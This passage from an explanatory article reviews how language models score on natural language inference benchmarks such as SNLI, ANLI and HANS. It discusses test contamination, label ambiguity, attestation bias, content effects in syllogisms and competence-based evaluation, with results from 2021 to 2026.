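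From this they argue that inference tests are still useful for comparing language models and for tracking the training of large ones. This is a good reason to use SNLI to gauge progress but a weaker reason to use it to measure inference, because larger networks do better on almost any language test.

### Had the models seen the answers?

SNLI's test pairs and labels have been public since 2015, so a language model may have read them in pretraining. Researchers call this contamination. Madaan and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens that a test item shares with the pretraining text. They counted an item as contaminated if such runs made up more than a certain share of it, and then calculated

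estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on uncontaminated items

If a model scored 85 percent on all items and 80 percent on the uncontaminated ones, the estimated gain from contamination would be 5 points. On SNLI the estimated gain was close to zero, even though a low threshold marked a large part of the dataset as contaminated. Madaan and colleagues suspect that most of the matches were premises, which come from a public collection of captions. Seeing a premise without its hypothesis and label doesn't reveal the answer.

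This is reassuring about the two models they trained themselves, whose pretraining text they could search. Only the result for the larger model bears on SNLI, because the smaller one had no good score that contamination could have inflated. The method may also miss some hypotheses, which average about eight words and are often too short to contain a run of eight tokens. The reassurance doesn't extend to GPT-4o or other commercial models, whose makers don't publish their training data and may have included inference datasets in later training.

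### Errors and split votes

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama got wrong, to see how much room for improvement was left. All 40 involved some ambiguity. In one, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people.

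Forty pairs are too few to rule out plain mistakes. If 7 percent of the model's errors were on unambiguous pairs, a random sample of 40 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The printed examples come from ChaosNLI, a set of pairs on which human annotators had already disagreed. If all 40 came from there, finding ambiguity in them was almost guaranteed. The exercise was not repeated on SNLI.

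They do report accuracy on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs, both against SNLI's gold label and against the label that most of 100 new voters chose. The last two rows of the table come from the original ChaosNLI work:

| Model | SNLI's gold label (%) | Most common of 100 votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 64.6 | 67.3 |
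| Mistral 7B | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9 | 67.8 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Always the same label | 44.7 | 53.7 |

Mistral 7B agrees with the 100 voters less often than a model that gives every pair the same label. Even the largest Llama scores 11 points below RoBERTa, a network about a thousand times smaller. RoBERTa had the advantage of training on hundreds of thousands of such pairs labeled by people. The seven open reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 nearly closed this gap after writing out their reasoning.

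### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer SNLI scores are hard to find, and none seems to have appeared by December 2026 for GPT-5, GPT-6, or recent Claude or Gemini models. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) note in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* that researchers now mostly test language models on broader benchmarks. Their own study covers MultiNLI and two other datasets but not SNLI.

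The most recent SNLI results are for open models. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, tested Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 2,000 pairs each from SNLI and ANLI. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tried six open models on ANLI's third round. These are the main prompted scores from the two years:

| Model | Test | Solved examples in prompt | Score (%) | Source |
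|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | 12 | 89.8 | Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | SNLI | 12 | 88.5 | Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SNLI | 3 | 76.8 | Jayaweera and colleagues, 2025 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | SNLI | 3 | 69.5 | Jayaweera and colleagues, 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | ANLI | 3 | 68.6 | Jayaweera and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ANLI, round 3 | 24 | 66.8 (macro-F1) | Perez and colleagues, 2026 |
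| GPT-4o | HANS | 0 | 82 | Min and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | MultiNLI | 0 | 91 | Min and colleagues, 2025 |

GPT-4o-mini is the most useful case for SNLI because it has been scored both with prompting and after fine-tuning. Srikanth and Rudinger got 89.8 percent by prompting it with twelve examples, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points because they tested it on 1,000 pairs. Stacey and colleagues got 92.5 percent, only 2.7 points more, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 SNLI pairs. So a language model can come close to 90 percent with very little opportunity to learn the dataset's patterns from its training pairs, unless its earlier training included them.

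It is odd that gpt-oss-120b, a newer model built for reasoning, scores 13 points lower. Its accuracy by label suggests why:

| Gold label | gpt-oss-120b, SNLI (%) | Llama-3.1-70B, SNLI (%) | gpt-oss-120b, ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 86.3 | 96.0 | 65.8 |
| Neutral | 95.8 | 57.1 | 76.1 |
| Contradiction | 47.5 | 53.4 | 63.9 |

Contradictions account for about 340 of gpt-oss-120b's 464 errors on SNLI. The model does better on ANLI's contradictions, although people wrote those to be difficult. On SNLI, the model had to label each hypothesis definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, and the prompt didn't include the assumption that the premise and hypothesis describe the same photograph. Without that assumption, "neither" is often the right answer for a pair labeled as a contradiction in SNLI.

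Other contradictions depend on what is plausible. One premise describes a woman with a headscarf and "a very big grin", and the hypothesis is "The woman has been shot." SNLI labels the pair a contradiction, though the premise doesn't strictly rule out the hypothesis. When Jayaweera and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a sentence of relevant background knowledge for each pair before labeling it, the model's accuracy on contradictions rose to 69.0 percent and its overall score to 79.2. They also report 85.3 percent for a version that used the background only when another model rated it helpful, but that isn't a fair test score because the rating model was given the gold label.

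The number of examples may also matter. Llama-3-70B scored 87.7 percent with Srikanth and Rudinger's twelve examples, 18 points more than the similar Llama-3.1-70B scored with three. The prompts differed in other ways, but twelve SNLI pairs would indicate fairly well how strictly to apply the labels.

On ANLI, Perez and colleagues report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the three labels. Without examples in the prompt, the three smallest models scored between 45.5 and 47.0 and the three largest between 60.0 and 61.5. Adding examples raised scores by 2 to 7 points, but this slightly overstates the gain because it compares each model's best prompt with its zero-shot result. ANLI's writers never tried to fool these models, but the best prompted scores are still far below those of the same kind of model on easier tests.

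The clearest progress is on HANS. GPT-4o scored 82 percent, compared with 52 percent for the fine-tuned BERT in the same paper, 76 percent for McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers, and 97 percent for linguists. But Min and colleagues also found that the score can rise without better inference. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87 percent, while its MultiNLI score fell from 91 to 75 percent. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model reject more entailments of every kind.

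### When stricter logic costs points

A reasoning model may lose points on SNLI because it is too strict. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, built 200 problems from ten patterns of inference, some of which are valid in formal logic but strange in conversation, or the other way round:

| Premise | Conclusion | Formally valid | Acceptable in everyday reasoning |
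|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 does not equal 5 | If 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside | Yes | No |
| You are obliged to tell the truth | You are obliged to tell the truth or lie | Yes | No |
| You may have cake or fruit | You may have cake | No | Yes |
| It might be raining | It might not be raining | No | Yes |

The four reasoning models were nearly perfect where logic and everyday judgment agree, but tended to follow logic where the two differ. They almost never gave the everyday answer on the pattern with the blue car. Telling them to judge by plausibility and common sense made everyday answers more common, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the formal-logic answer about as often as the everyday one.

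The researchers chose the everyday labels by analyzing each pattern, not by surveying people, and a person trained in logic would defend many of the models' answers. So these results don't show that the models are bad at inference. They suggest that gpt-oss-120b reads sentences more strictly than SNLI's voters did, which fits its low score on SNLI's contradictions. A model could therefore score lower on SNLI as it gets better at logic.

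Newer models also have weaknesses that strictness may not explain. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (November 2026) tests models on Japanese words that work like "only" or "also". Some of its problems depend on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Ken also came" presupposes that somebody else came. GPT-5.2 scored 85.1 percent overall but only 41.5 percent on these problems. The small Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that didn't score low on them, so they may partly test which label a model prefers.

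### Familiar statements

Prompted models can also take a shortcut of their own, labeling a hypothesis as entailed because it matches what they learned about the world in training. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call this attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs of sentences that mention the same two names but differ in the verb phrase.

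Researchers first asked LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM whether each hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, so that the premise rarely entailed the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. With the new premises, the models answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. About 10 percent of the new pairs were real entailments, which could explain part of the difference if they were more common among the hypotheses the models had called true.

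McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names with other real names of the same type, which doesn't change the right answer. If India exports tons of rice, it exports rice, and if Helsinki exports tons of apples, it exports apples. When the new names were well known, the share of entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 92.3 to 55.3 percent.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers compared a model's scores on pairs where its belief about the hypothesis pointed to the right label with its scores on pairs where that belief pointed to the wrong one. Scores run from 0 for random answers to 100 for perfect ones. RTE-1 is the dataset from the first RTE challenge.

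| Model | Verb pairs: belief helps | Verb pairs: belief misleads | RTE-1: belief helps | RTE-1: belief misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

The bias nearly destroys performance on the verb pairs, but PaLM loses less than 4 points on RTE-1, whose sentences are more ordinary.

Attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only problem, but *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it comes from facts learned in pretraining, while a hypothesis-only classifier exploits patterns in a particular dataset. SNLI is largely protected from attestation bias because its hypotheses are about unnamed people in photographs, and a model can't recall from pretraining whether "the man" is asleep. For the same reason, SNLI can't detect the bias, so a model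 could score 90 percent on it and still answer questions about a company's report from memory rather than from the text.

Later tests mostly use syllogisms, which separate logic from belief more cleanly. "All flowers are animals, and roses are flowers, so roses are animals" is valid although its conclusion is false. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. Its organizers penalize any influence of belief, which they call the content effect (CE):

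score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

With 90 percent accuracy and no content effect, a system scores 90. A content effect of 1 lowers that to about 53.

Models may be reasoning and recalling facts at the same time. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that in 2025 Kim and colleagues traced the parts of language models that handle syllogisms. They found mechanisms that work regardless of content but are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world.

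Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often wrote plausible-looking steps towards the conclusion they already believed. However, it limited answers to 512 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often use. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it. It found a significant bias towards the old belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Qwen3-32B with extended thinking showed almost no bias when reasoning about general rules and their exceptions, with a gap of only 0.008.

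The benefit of thinking varies between models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked models questions about plausible and implausible sentences with nested clauses. On easy questions about the most complex sentences, thinking raised Claude's accuracy by 13.7 points for plausible sentences and 48.9 for implausible ones, so Claude depended less on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences.

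### One rule, up to 1,024 names

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object to judging reasoning by accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They instead test whether a model applies one simple rule regardless of a problem's size or wording. In their October 2026 experiments, each problem describes the order of names in a line. For example, given that Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Cal, and Cal is in front of Dan, the model must say whether Amy is in front of Dan. The number of names ranges from 4 to 1,024. Each problem also has a second version that shuffles the statements and rewords some of them, for instance changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy".

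Write R for the share of problems with both versions right, D for both wrong and U for exactly one right. Then

R + D + U = 1

mean accuracy = R + U/2

With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 had R = 56.8 percent and U = 32.7 percent, so its mean accuracy was about 73 percent, and its answer to nearly a third of the problems depended on the wording. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered its accuracy on the original versions from 93.1 to 70.9 percent, averaged over all sizes.

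These failures belong to models working with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.4 did much better when it could reason before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Original version right (%) | Reworded version right (%) | Same result on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

In a separate test with 2,048 names, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94.0 percent of the original versions right but only 65.0 percent of the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the problems, so length may not be the only cause.

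They conclude that even strong models fail their strict condition for competence, which requires correct answers across the whole family of problems. They take the distinction between competence and performance from Noam Chomsky, who held that a speaker can know the grammar and still get lost in a very long sentence. By the same reasoning, a model that makes mistakes when a problem has 2,048 names may still have learned the rule.

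The near-perfect scores also prove less than they seem to. The question is always about the two ends of the line, so a model needs only one statement about Amy, because if she is in front of anybody, she must be first. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. The test is better evidence that a model's answer stays the same when the wording changes than that the model can follow a chain of a thousand steps.

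### Old failures and new models

Much of the evidence against SNLI scores comes from BERT and its contemporaries, so it doesn't necessarily show what language models in general can't do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021) warned against treating results from older models as general limits. He cited a 2017 study in which text added to the passages fooled reading-comprehension systems. The best system in that study scored 39 on the altered passages, and by 2019 a newer model scored 69, but researchers went on citing the study as a finding about current systems.

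Bowman also checked ten papers analyzing pretrained models, all from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Anyone surveying such work will compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman agrees that hype is a problem, but argues that understating what models can do makes researchers less credible and society less prepared for stronger systems.

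Bowman also calls absolute scores on adversarial tests such as ANLI "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", because their makers select pairs that a target model gets wrong. Even a careful person would score zero on a test made up only of questions where they disagreed with the majority. The argument is weaker for models that ANLI's writers never targeted, such as Gemma 3 or gpt-oss-120b. Bowman leaves open whether such tests can rank models.

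*LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, from June 2026, is an example of the problem. It concludes that prompted language models are still far from human performance on general inference, but it cites only Llama-2 and Mistral, the better of which had an F1 score of 51.77. Those models are years old, and their results can't support a claim about language models in 2026. GPT-5.2's trouble with presuppositions would have been better evidence.

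Newer models' successes don't show that older models with high SNLI scores could infer. BERT scored above 90 percent on SNLI but failed nearly all of MoNLI's negated pairs.

Mathematical proofs now give more direct evidence that models can deduce than any set of sentence pairs does. In 2026, AI models solved open problems in mathematics, and Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, has checked several of their proofs. A model that writes such a proof has produced a long chain of valid deductions. This doesn't validate SNLI scores, because models passed 90 percent on SNLI years before any could write such proofs. SNLI also tests for what people would conclude from a caption, which often doesn't strictly follow from it.
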